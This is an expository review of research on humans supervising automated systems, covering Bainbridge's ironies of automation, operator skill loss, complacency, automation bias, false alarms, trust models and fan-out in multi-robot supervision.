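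Sheridan had given designers similar advice in 1976. He called one option "In-the-loop participation (manual control)", a phrase Gawron quotes. Wickens and Kessel described a person monitoring a system as removed from the control loop. In the 1970s, then, researchers on supervisory control still used "in the loop" as engineers had in the 1950s, for a person who was controlling the system. They would have described a pilot watching an autopilot as outside the loop, whereas current usage is "on the loop".

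### What monitoring does not teach

Each student in the 1977 experiment had both controlled and monitored, so what they learned from controlling may have helped them monitor. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore gave the two roles to different people. Eighteen male students worked for six days in three groups, some of which changed roles after the third day.

| Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 | Result in the second period |
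|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Monitored | Detected failures better than people who were new to monitoring |
| Monitored | Controlled | Had a small advantage on the first day of testing, which was gone by the second |
| Monitored | Monitored | Did not improve |

This time the controllers were faster and more accurate than the monitors, and the gap was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The monitors did about as well as before, but the controllers did much better. Kessel and Wickens thought that the earlier students had learned to rely on the screen while monitoring and had kept doing so when they used the control stick.

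The third group had spent just as long in the laboratory as the people who started with manual control, so familiarity with the equipment doesn't explain why former controllers made better monitors. Kessel and Wickens added in the journal version of the study, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), that monitors with manual experience relied on different cues from those without it.

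The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only six people. The experiment also did not directly test skill loss, since nobody stopped practising for long enough to lose a skill. It does suggest that people who have only ever monitored a system will be worse at noticing its failures than people who once controlled it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants such as chemical works. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the problems with human operators worse instead of removing them. Her paper is only five pages long, and it is an argument from other people's studies, not an experiment. It runs roughly like this:

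1. Designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can.
2. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
3. To take over, the operator needs manual skill, an understanding of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People gain and keep all three by controlling the process, which the machine now does.
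5. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than routine control did.
6. Designers installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

Operators are left with a job that only someone still controlling the process could do well. They become more important as the automation improves, because the remaining situations are the ones nobody planned for.

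Bainbridge's argument depends most on the fourth premise, which she recognised doesn't hold everywhere. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in their normal work, so her argument applies most strongly to automation that rarely fails.

### Losing the skill

Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output goes smoothly to its target instead of swinging back and forth around it, as it does under an inexperienced operator. Bainbridge argued that physical skills get worse without use, especially the fine judgment of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one.

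Gain and timing are also the two things that determine stability in the crossover model. In the earlier example, an operator with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second had a safety margin of 44 degrees. If lack of practice lengthens the delay to 0.3 seconds, the margin falls to 21 degrees. If the operator instead overcorrects and raises the frequency to 6, it also falls to 21. An operator who does both has a total lag of 193 degrees, which is past the limit of 180, and the machine goes into a growing oscillation. (A chemical plant responds far more slowly than the machines in those experiments, but the same reasoning applies.)

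When the process starts to swing, an operator who is out of practice also finds it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last correction.

Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. Operators facing an unfamiliar fault have to work out a strategy from their knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall knowledge less easily if they rarely use it, and they develop this kind only by trying things and seeing the results, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Kessel and Wickens's first group is comparable to those former manual operators, and their third group to the next generation.

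### Losing track of the process

A skilled operator can still be unprepared if they don't know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge called knowledge of the current state of the process "working storage". It consists of the results of the operator's own predictions and decisions, including plans for what to do next, rather than a set of readings held in memory like a telephone number. It takes time to build, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

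An operator who has to take over at short notice doesn't have those minutes, and must act on very little information until they have had time to check the plant and think. Fitts and his colleagues described the same problem in 1951, when they doubted that an alarm could prepare an air traffic controller to take over.

Later researchers discussed much of this under the heading of situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and foreseeing what follows. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, sorted the problems of supervisory control into loss of situation awareness and skill decay. An operator can lose track of a process within minutes and recover after studying the displays, but skills decay more slowly and come back only with practice.

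### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge argued that operators still need skill and a detailed picture even if they only have to watch the automation and call for help. One reason is that whoever answers the call may be just as out of practice. She also cited Mackworth's research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

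Her wording is stronger than the evidence. Mackworth's subjects missed more signals as their watch went on, but they still caught nearly three-quarters of them in the last half-hour, though that may be far too few for a nuclear plant.

Bainbridge's other objection would apply even to a monitor who never got tired. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, asking on what basis a person could accept or reject a decision if human judgment isn't good enough to make it.

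That is true of only some decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A pilot may be unable to calculate the most economical route across an ocean but can see at once that a proposed route passes through a storm. A person can catch errors of that kind even in the work of a better planner, but will miss those they could find only by repeating the calculation.

The job can also be unpleasant. Bainbridge described it as very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to gain the skills the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

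### Bainbridge's remedies

If a process can stop cheaply and safely, Bainbridge wanted it to shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight can't do that, so someone or something must stabilise it. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it takes seconds, even an operator who had been controlling the process would have no warning, so the response must be automatic and reliable. If designers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. If a failure develops at an intermediate speed, operators may be able to gain time with responses practised in a realistic simulator until they are automatic.

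She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to keep up their manual skill, or giving them simulator practice where that isn't feasible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic that employers trained operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

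For monitoring, she recommended alarms, including alarms on the alarms, and displays that show target values next to actual ones. Too many flashing lights would confuse people, as the operators at Three Mile Island had found when more than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too large to correct.

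In a 1968 simulator study by Donald Vreuls and colleagues, pilots detected autopilot failures more reliably when the failures were obvious. Gawron reports that they missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped responding during the final approach, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice an autopilot that had stopped responding and 7.2 seconds to notice one that was steering off course.

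Artificial failures would keep operators busy by giving them more to detect, but Bainbridge expected this to make operators lose trust in the system. She argued that if operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Few designers would welcome this, since efficiency is part of the reason they automate.

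She was also wary of letting the computer give advice, because operators who follow it get no practice in solving problems themselves. An experiment with 30 maritime students supports her concern. José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier gave some of them a system that diagnosed faults automatically, and others a system that gave the same advice only after the student had entered values from the affected equipment. According to Gawron, the students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed both systems, the students who had entered values solved problems in a more structured way.

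Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose similar remedies for AI agents in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They cite Bainbridge and call for deliberate points of friction in the software, rotation of the people who supervise it, and procedures that preserve their skill in the underlying work.

### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave the difficulty its usual name in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They meant that operators of an automated system are at a disadvantage when it fails and they have to take over. "Out of the loop" here describes a person who has a part in the system but has lost track of what the system is doing, whereas the phrase in Joseph Shea's 1963 list concerned whether to give a person a part at all.

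Endsley and Kiris tested the idea with car navigation problems and an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. Each participant worked at one of five levels of automation until the expert system failed, and then had to make the decisions alone.

| Level | Expert system | Person | Closest current phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Does nothing | Decides and acts | None: the person does the work |
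| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts | In the loop |
| Consensual | Decides and acts, if the person agrees | Agrees or refuses | In the loop |
| Monitored | Decides and acts, unless the person objects | Can veto | On the loop |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Has no control | Out of the loop, by design |

Recovery was measured by how long people took to decide after the failure. Those who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had worked manually, and intermediate levels of automation slowed people less. Situation awareness followed a similar pattern, with the greatest loss under full automation.

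People using higher levels of automation were about as good as the manual group at reporting basic facts about the situation, but worse at understanding what those facts meant for their goals. This is evidence that they had not simply stopped looking. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from actively working through a problem to passively receiving the answer. Bainbridge had made a similar point about working storage.

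The experiment was limited in two ways. It was short, so it measured the loss of awareness but not the decay of skill. It also gave people some time to make their decisions, whereas a driver or pilot may have only seconds. Researchers on automated cars later studied takeover time as a separate subject.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If intermediate levels do less harm, designers face a trade-off between better routine performance and people's ability to cope when the automation fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), the review of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning later drew on. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and, less consistently, workload fell. But people also had poorer situation awareness and performed worse after a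 failure. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, which are the second and third of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had described. A controller whose display predicts where two aircraft will be in five minutes still has to work out what to do, but if the system also recommends a turn, the controller loses the practice and understanding that come from working it out.

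Most participants in those experiments were students who had just learned the task. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning therefore looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control room simulator. They reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that they did not find it, and they questioned whether nuclear plant designers should rely on the laboratory results.

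Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation it used and to its measure of situation awareness, and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, which is one side of the trade-off. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings supported the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in a further reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

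Small samples are hard to avoid in this field because licensed operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive. Still, the students' results may not carry over to professional crews, who have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice what one person misses. Any of these could protect them from a loss that shows up clearly in someone working alone on a new task.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

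Experiments lasting a few hours or days can't show what happens to a skill over a career. Airline pilots are a better group to study for that, because many of them fly by hand for only a few minutes of each flight.

Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The Relationship between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, tested 66 professional pilots. The more the pilots had flown recently, the better they controlled the aircraft by hand, particularly its airspeed. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

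Neither comparison followed the same pilots over time, and long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they are used to. Still, the finding about recent practice is what we would expect if pilots lose the skill through disuse, and it is hard to explain by the weaker pilots having learned less in the first place.

Stephen Casner and colleagues were more positive about hand flying in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed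 instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The results are compatible if hand skills fade enough to measure but not enough to cause serious trouble on most flights. Casner's findings matter more for training. If an airline responded to skill loss only by having pilots fly by hand more often, the pilots would be practising the skills they had kept best. They would also need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer's help.

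### Endoscopists after working with AI

In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported a possible case of skill loss from AI in medicine. They studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. After the centres introduced it, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had its help.

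The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The nineteen doctors who performed them had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
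| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI's help, the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it is large enough to matter to patients.

But the study was observational, so it shows that detection fell after the AI arrived, not that the AI caused the fall. The two periods involved different patients, who may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same winter. The doctors may also have been busier, as the study covers 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three.

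The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Detection was lower after the change even when the doctors had the AI's help, although many trials have found that such systems raise detection. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had lowered detection in all the examinations.

Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they had grown used to waiting for the computer to mark suspicious areas. The hands-on practice Bainbridge recommended might not correct that by itself, because these doctors were still examining many patients without AI. To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, and test both groups without it before and after.

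## From 1992: trust, complacency and the decision to intervene

A supervisor who has kept their skills and knows what a process is doing still has to decide whether to step in. Some people leave a failing machine alone, while others, like the night operators Bainbridge described, prefer manual control even when the machine works better than they do.

In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See credit Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with machines, as it shapes how they deal with each other. They treat trust as an attitude that affects, along with other factors, whether someone relies on a machine. For example, a pilot may distrust an autopilot but leave it on because there is too much else to do.

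### Trust in a simulated pasteurization plant

John Lee ran four experiments on trust for his doctorate at the University of Illinois, where Neville Moray chaired his committee. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes all four, and Lee and Moray published the main findings in journal articles in 1992 and 1994. The operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant, which has to heat a liquid enough to kill bacteria without spoiling it. They could replace any of the plant's three automatic controllers with manual control. They rated how much they trusted the controllers and, in later experiments, how confident they were in their own manual control.

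In the first experiment, some faults were brief and others continued. Both kinds affected trust over several trials, so trust did not fully recover as soon as a brief fault ended.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an operator rates trust at 8 out of 10 and self-confidence at 6. A fault lasting one trial cuts trust to 4, and 60 percent of the remaining loss carries over from each trial to the next. Trust then rises to 5.6 after one good trial and to about 6.6 after two. If the operator prefers manual control whenever self-confidence is higher than trust, the one-trial fault leads to two trials of manual control. The return to automatic control could take longer in practice, because someone who has switched a controller off can't see that it is working properly again.

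Lee and Moray found that operators did tend to choose in this way. They generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true. With $T$ for trust and $S$ for self-confidence, the rule is

$$\text{use manual control if } S > T$$

People do not switch the instant one rating passes the other, so the full model also included habit and personal preference. In simplified notation,

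$$A_t = \phi A_{t-1} + \beta\,(T_t - S_t) + b + e_t$$

Here $A_t$ is how much the operator uses automatic control in trial $t$, and $\phi$ measures how much of the previous trial's behaviour carries over. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the effect of the difference between trust and self-confidence, $b$ is the operator's preference for one kind of control, and $e_t$ is what the model doesn't explain.

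The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence do not explain all of this close fit. The model also included the previous trial, which would predict well by itself because people who used automatic control in one trial were likely to use it in the next. In the third experiment, Lee found that the same model worked with different faults and that each operator's leaning matched their general attitude to automation.

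How well the rule works depends on how accurate the two beliefs are. An operator with too much self-confidence will switch off a controller that would have done better. Operators also lose skill without practice, and their self-confidence may not fall to match.

Bonnie Muir and Moray used a similar plant in experiments published in 1996. They found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's output. They also proposed that people trust a new machine first out of faith, then because it seems dependable, and finally because they can predict it. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with undergraduates and did not find that faith was the best predictor of overall trust. The order in which trust develops is therefore less certain than the finding that faults reduce it.

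Lee's fourth experiment recorded what information the operators looked at. They checked distrusted automation more often than trusted automation, so a fault in a trusted controller could go unnoticed for longer.

### Complacency in a flight simulation

Accident investigators already used the word "complacency" for checking too little. Coders at NASA's aviation incident-reporting system used it for self-satisfaction that might make someone less vigilant because they wrongly assumed all was well, but no experiment had shown that automation caused it.

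*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described an early version of such an experiment. Twenty-four adults worked on three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four engine gauges.

Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. The automation usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. If the person missed the fault, it corrected itself after ten seconds.

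For half of the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers expected people who saw constant reliability to settle on an opinion of the machine and stop questioning that opinion.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the full study, which comprised two experiments with 40 people in all. People detected about 82 percent of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability varied, and about 33 percent when its reliability was constant. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the failures very efficiently in both conditions.

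The person's detection rate made a large difference to how many faults the person and the automation caught together. Averaged over the two reliability levels, the automation caught 11.5 faults in each block of 16 and left 4.5 to the person. If the person detected 33 percent of those, the two together caught about 13 faults, or 81 percent. If the person detected 82 percent, they caught about 15.2, or 95 percent.

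Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven of the sixteen faults in every block monitored no better than people whose automation missed two. Trust doesn't easily explain this, because people had little reason to trust automation that missed so many faults. The change in reliability may have reminded the other group that the automation needed watching, but the experiment doesn't show what they were thinking.

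The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment. The constant group then detected more faults than it had with the automation on, but still fewer than the other group, although both had performed equally well in practice. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this could make a total automation failure dangerous even when the automation was 99 percent reliable.

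### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Neville Moray and the Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks on the best possible schedule will miss some failures. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that they checked less often. They also objected to the word itself. According to Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in safety investigations, Moray and Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

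The figures from the flight simulation fit this objection well. A fault was visible for ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and never misread them would catch a third of the faults. To catch 82 percent, they would have to look about every 12 seconds. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and missed faults went away by themselves. Looking every 30 seconds may have been a reasonable way to follow those instructions.

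In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to calculate the best schedule for dividing attention among the tasks, using a model that assigned penalties to different schedules. They found that the best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties for their monitoring than the others, which looks like complacency. But those people also became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse.

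How often an operator should check the automation depends on the costs chosen, so researchers must agree on the costs before they can agree on who was complacent. In the simplified cost model from the discussion of sampling, a person would need to check automation that leaves them seven faults about 1.9 times as often as automation that leaves them two (1.9 is roughly the square root of 7/2).

### Complacency as a matter of attention

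Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, a German psychologist, answered in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accepted that complacency means checking less often than some standard requires, and that researchers should measure operators' checking as well as the failures they miss. But they didn't think researchers had to abandon the concept. They explained complacency by where people direct their attention, so the word implies less blame.

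On their account, people give manual tasks priority over the automated one because nothing else will do the manual tasks. This explains why the effect disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. It also fits eye-movement evidence. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2005 that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict after their automated aid failed had looked at the radar display less than those who noticed the conflict.

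People can also look at something without taking it in. In a 1997 experiment, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues put the automated gauges in the middle of the joystick task, where participants were already looking, but the participants still missed failures. Even a good schedule of when and where people look can't describe this kind of lapse.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They did not find the best schedule for a busy cockpit. Their answer works best where the required checks are easy to list. If a computer diagnoses a leaking valve, for example, researchers can list the readings that would confirm the diagnosis and count how many the person examined.

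### Automation bias

The gauges in the flight simulation did not recommend actions. When a computer does, people can make a second kind of mistake by following a wrong recommendation. In the 1990s, the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used "automation bias" for the tendency to let automated cues replace one's own search for evidence, and they named both kinds of mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the computer did not flag it. An error of commission is following the computer's recommendation even though other information shows that it is wrong.

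Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without such a computer in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight and had to respond to certain readings on their instruments. Half also had an aid that announced these readings and recommended responses. The experimenters told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right.

On six occasions the aid did not announce an event that the instruments showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these events, and students with it to 59 percent. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

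The first result is stronger because students in both groups saw the same instruments and only the aid differed. The 65 percent figure has no such comparison because students without an aid had no bad advice to follow.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator in 1998. The pilots missed more than half of the automation failures the researchers had planted. They also shut down an engine after a false fire message that other instruments did not support, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. These false memories suggest that they had not properly weighed the message against the other evidence. But obeying a doubtful fire message can be a sound decision, because a pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft.

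Similar errors occur in medicine. In a 2012 review of research on automation bias, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies in which clinicians received computer advice, and found that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. This average is of little use for judging a particular system, because the harm also depends on how often the system's advice is wrong and how much its correct advice helps.

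Omission errors look much like the failures in Parasuraman's experiments, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same limits on attention. The main practical difference is that a supervisor who gets no warning must look for problems unprompted to catch the error, while one who gets a wrong recommendation at least knows there is something to check.

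### When most alarms are false

Supervisors also make the opposite mistake and ignore warnings, partly because most alarms can be false when failures are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, and an alarm detects 99 percent of failures but also goes off in 5 percent of normal cases, about 98 percent of its alarms will be false.

| In 100,000 cases | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 99 | 1 |
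| 99,900 normal cases | 4,995 | 94,905 |

There are 5,094 alarms, and 99 of them are real:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.019$$

About 2 percent of alarms, or one in 51, are real. A failure is about 19 times as likely after an alarm as before it, but failures are so rare that one is still unlikely. To make half of the alarms real without losing detections, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent of normal cases to about 0.1 percent.

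Whether to respond depends on the costs. If $p$ is the chance that the alarm is real, $H$ the harm that a response would prevent and $C$ the cost of responding, it pays to respond when

$$pH > C$$

With this alarm, intervening makes sense only if the harm is at least 51 times the cost of intervening. If stopping a production line costs $10,000, stopping it at every alarm makes sense only if a failure would cost more than about $515,000. If a failure would cost less, ignoring the alarm is the better choice on average, even though the operator will sometimes ignore a real one. After an accident, however, investigators see only the real alarm that the operator ignored, and not the false ones.

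The answer changes if the operator can check a second gauge at a cost of $10. Checking is worthwhile for any failure that would cost more than about $515. If the second gauge is as accurate as the alarm and its errors are independent, the chance of a real failure when both give a warning is 28 percent. Stopping the line is then worthwhile if the failure would cost at least about $35,500.

People adjust to false alarms, though not always in the best way. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that about nine people in ten responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real. If 75 percent of alarms are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it is better to respond to every alarm, and be right 75 percent of the time, than to respond to a random 75 percent of them and be right only 62.5 percent of the time.

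False alarms do not make every supervisor ignore real ones. Wickens and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres in 2009 and judged nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real. The controllers could see the traffic themselves and had often acted before the alert. An operator with no other source of information could not have distinguished real alerts from false ones as well.

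### Remedies that researchers have tested

Letting people experience a machine's failures works better than telling them it can fail. The warning alone has little effect, since the participants in most of these experiments already knew that. In 2008, Jennifer Bahner, Manzey and a colleague trained 24 people to manage a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. The computer gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis than the other trainees did, but still not all of them.

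That experiment had a clear standard for how much to check, which is what Moray and Inagaki had asked for. People checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. In any one case, however, most people who checked too little suffered no consequences, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether teamwork and training reduced errors. Crews of two made about as many errors as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias and told people to verify recommendations reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, which makes sense because people have nothing to verify when the computer makes no recommendation. In a separate experiment, people made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.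 The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which is consistent with these results if "prevent" means eliminate.

Another approach is to show operators how reliable the machine is at each moment. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 pilots and an aid that diagnosed whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail, which require different responses. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its changing confidence in its diagnosis, and they stalled the simulated aircraft less often. Operators who see the confidence change can judge which answers to check, instead of trusting them all equally as a single average encourages them to do. This helps only if the machine's confidence is accurate.

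Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Learning why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust, whether or not the aid deserved it.

Some evidence also supports occasionally returning operators to manual control. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave people ten minutes of manual control partway through a long period of automation. When the automation resumed, those people detected more of its failures than people who had used it without a break. Bainbridge had recommended the same practice to preserve manual skill.

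Switching between manual and automatic control could itself cause errors. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with 24 young adults who alternated between the two in ten-minute blocks. Their manual performance was no worse after the automatic periods, and automating one task helped them with some of the others, although that benefit shrank with practice. Each group had only six people, and they were away from manual control for only ten minutes at a time, so the result doesn't apply to a pilot who has not flown by hand for a month.

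### Recent meta-analyses

Most of these experiments tested whether a remedy changed how people checked or how many errors they made. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to compare people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it did better than people alone.

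Adding AI tended to improve on people's performance when they were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make things worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required people to make a decision, and supervision consists largely of such tasks.

A person supervising a machine that performs better than they do can improve on its results only by overruling it mostly when it is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, calls this appropriate reliance. Under Lee and Moray's rule, a supervisor compares overall trust in the machine with overall self-confidence. That comparison may be enough to choose a mode of control for the next few minutes, but a supervisor who reviews single decisions needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and knowing its average reliability is not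 enough for that.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not find that showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made a significant difference to the combined result, although designers often hope the machine can supply this information. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues similarly found that people who saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation did no better than people who saw the recommendation alone. These averages cover many designs and tasks, so they don't contradict McGuirl and Sarter's result with pilots. Those pilots had a warning that changed during the flight and a physical situation they understood, while many people in the newer experiments had neither.

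## From 2000: one supervisor for many machines, and the phrase "on the loop"

In the last of Sheridan's six stages, one person supervises several processes, each with its own computer. Military drones had made this a practical concern by the early 2000s, because each drone occupied a ground crew, and flying more drones required more crews unless one person could supervise several. Researchers therefore tried to calculate fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise at once.

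### Neglect time and interaction effort

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculated fan-out from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction effort is roughly how long the user needs to deal with the robot before leaving it alone again.

Their example was a robot crossing a field of rocks and trees. The user gives it a compass direction and can then ignore it until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. The neglect time would be longer if the robot could steer around a tree by itself, and shorter if the field had more obstacles.

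With $NT$ for neglect time and $IE$ for interaction effort, one robot takes up the fraction $IE/(NT + IE)$ of the user's time. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IE}{IE}$$

Suppose the user can neglect each robot for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds to deal with it. Each robot takes up 30 seconds in every 150, or a fifth of the user's time, so the user can supervise five. A car has almost no neglect time, so one person can't drive two at once.

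A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot might work alone for longer if its user gave it instructions in formal logic, but writing them could take too much effort. If neglect time doubled to 240 seconds and interaction effort tripled to 90 seconds, fan-out would fall from 5 to about 3.7. Slowing the robots down also lengthens neglect time. At half speed, the robots in the example would take 240 seconds to reach an obstacle, and fan-out would rise to nine. But the user would still complete only one interaction every 30 seconds, and each would get a robot only as far as the next obstacle, so the nine slow robots would do no more work than the five fast ones.

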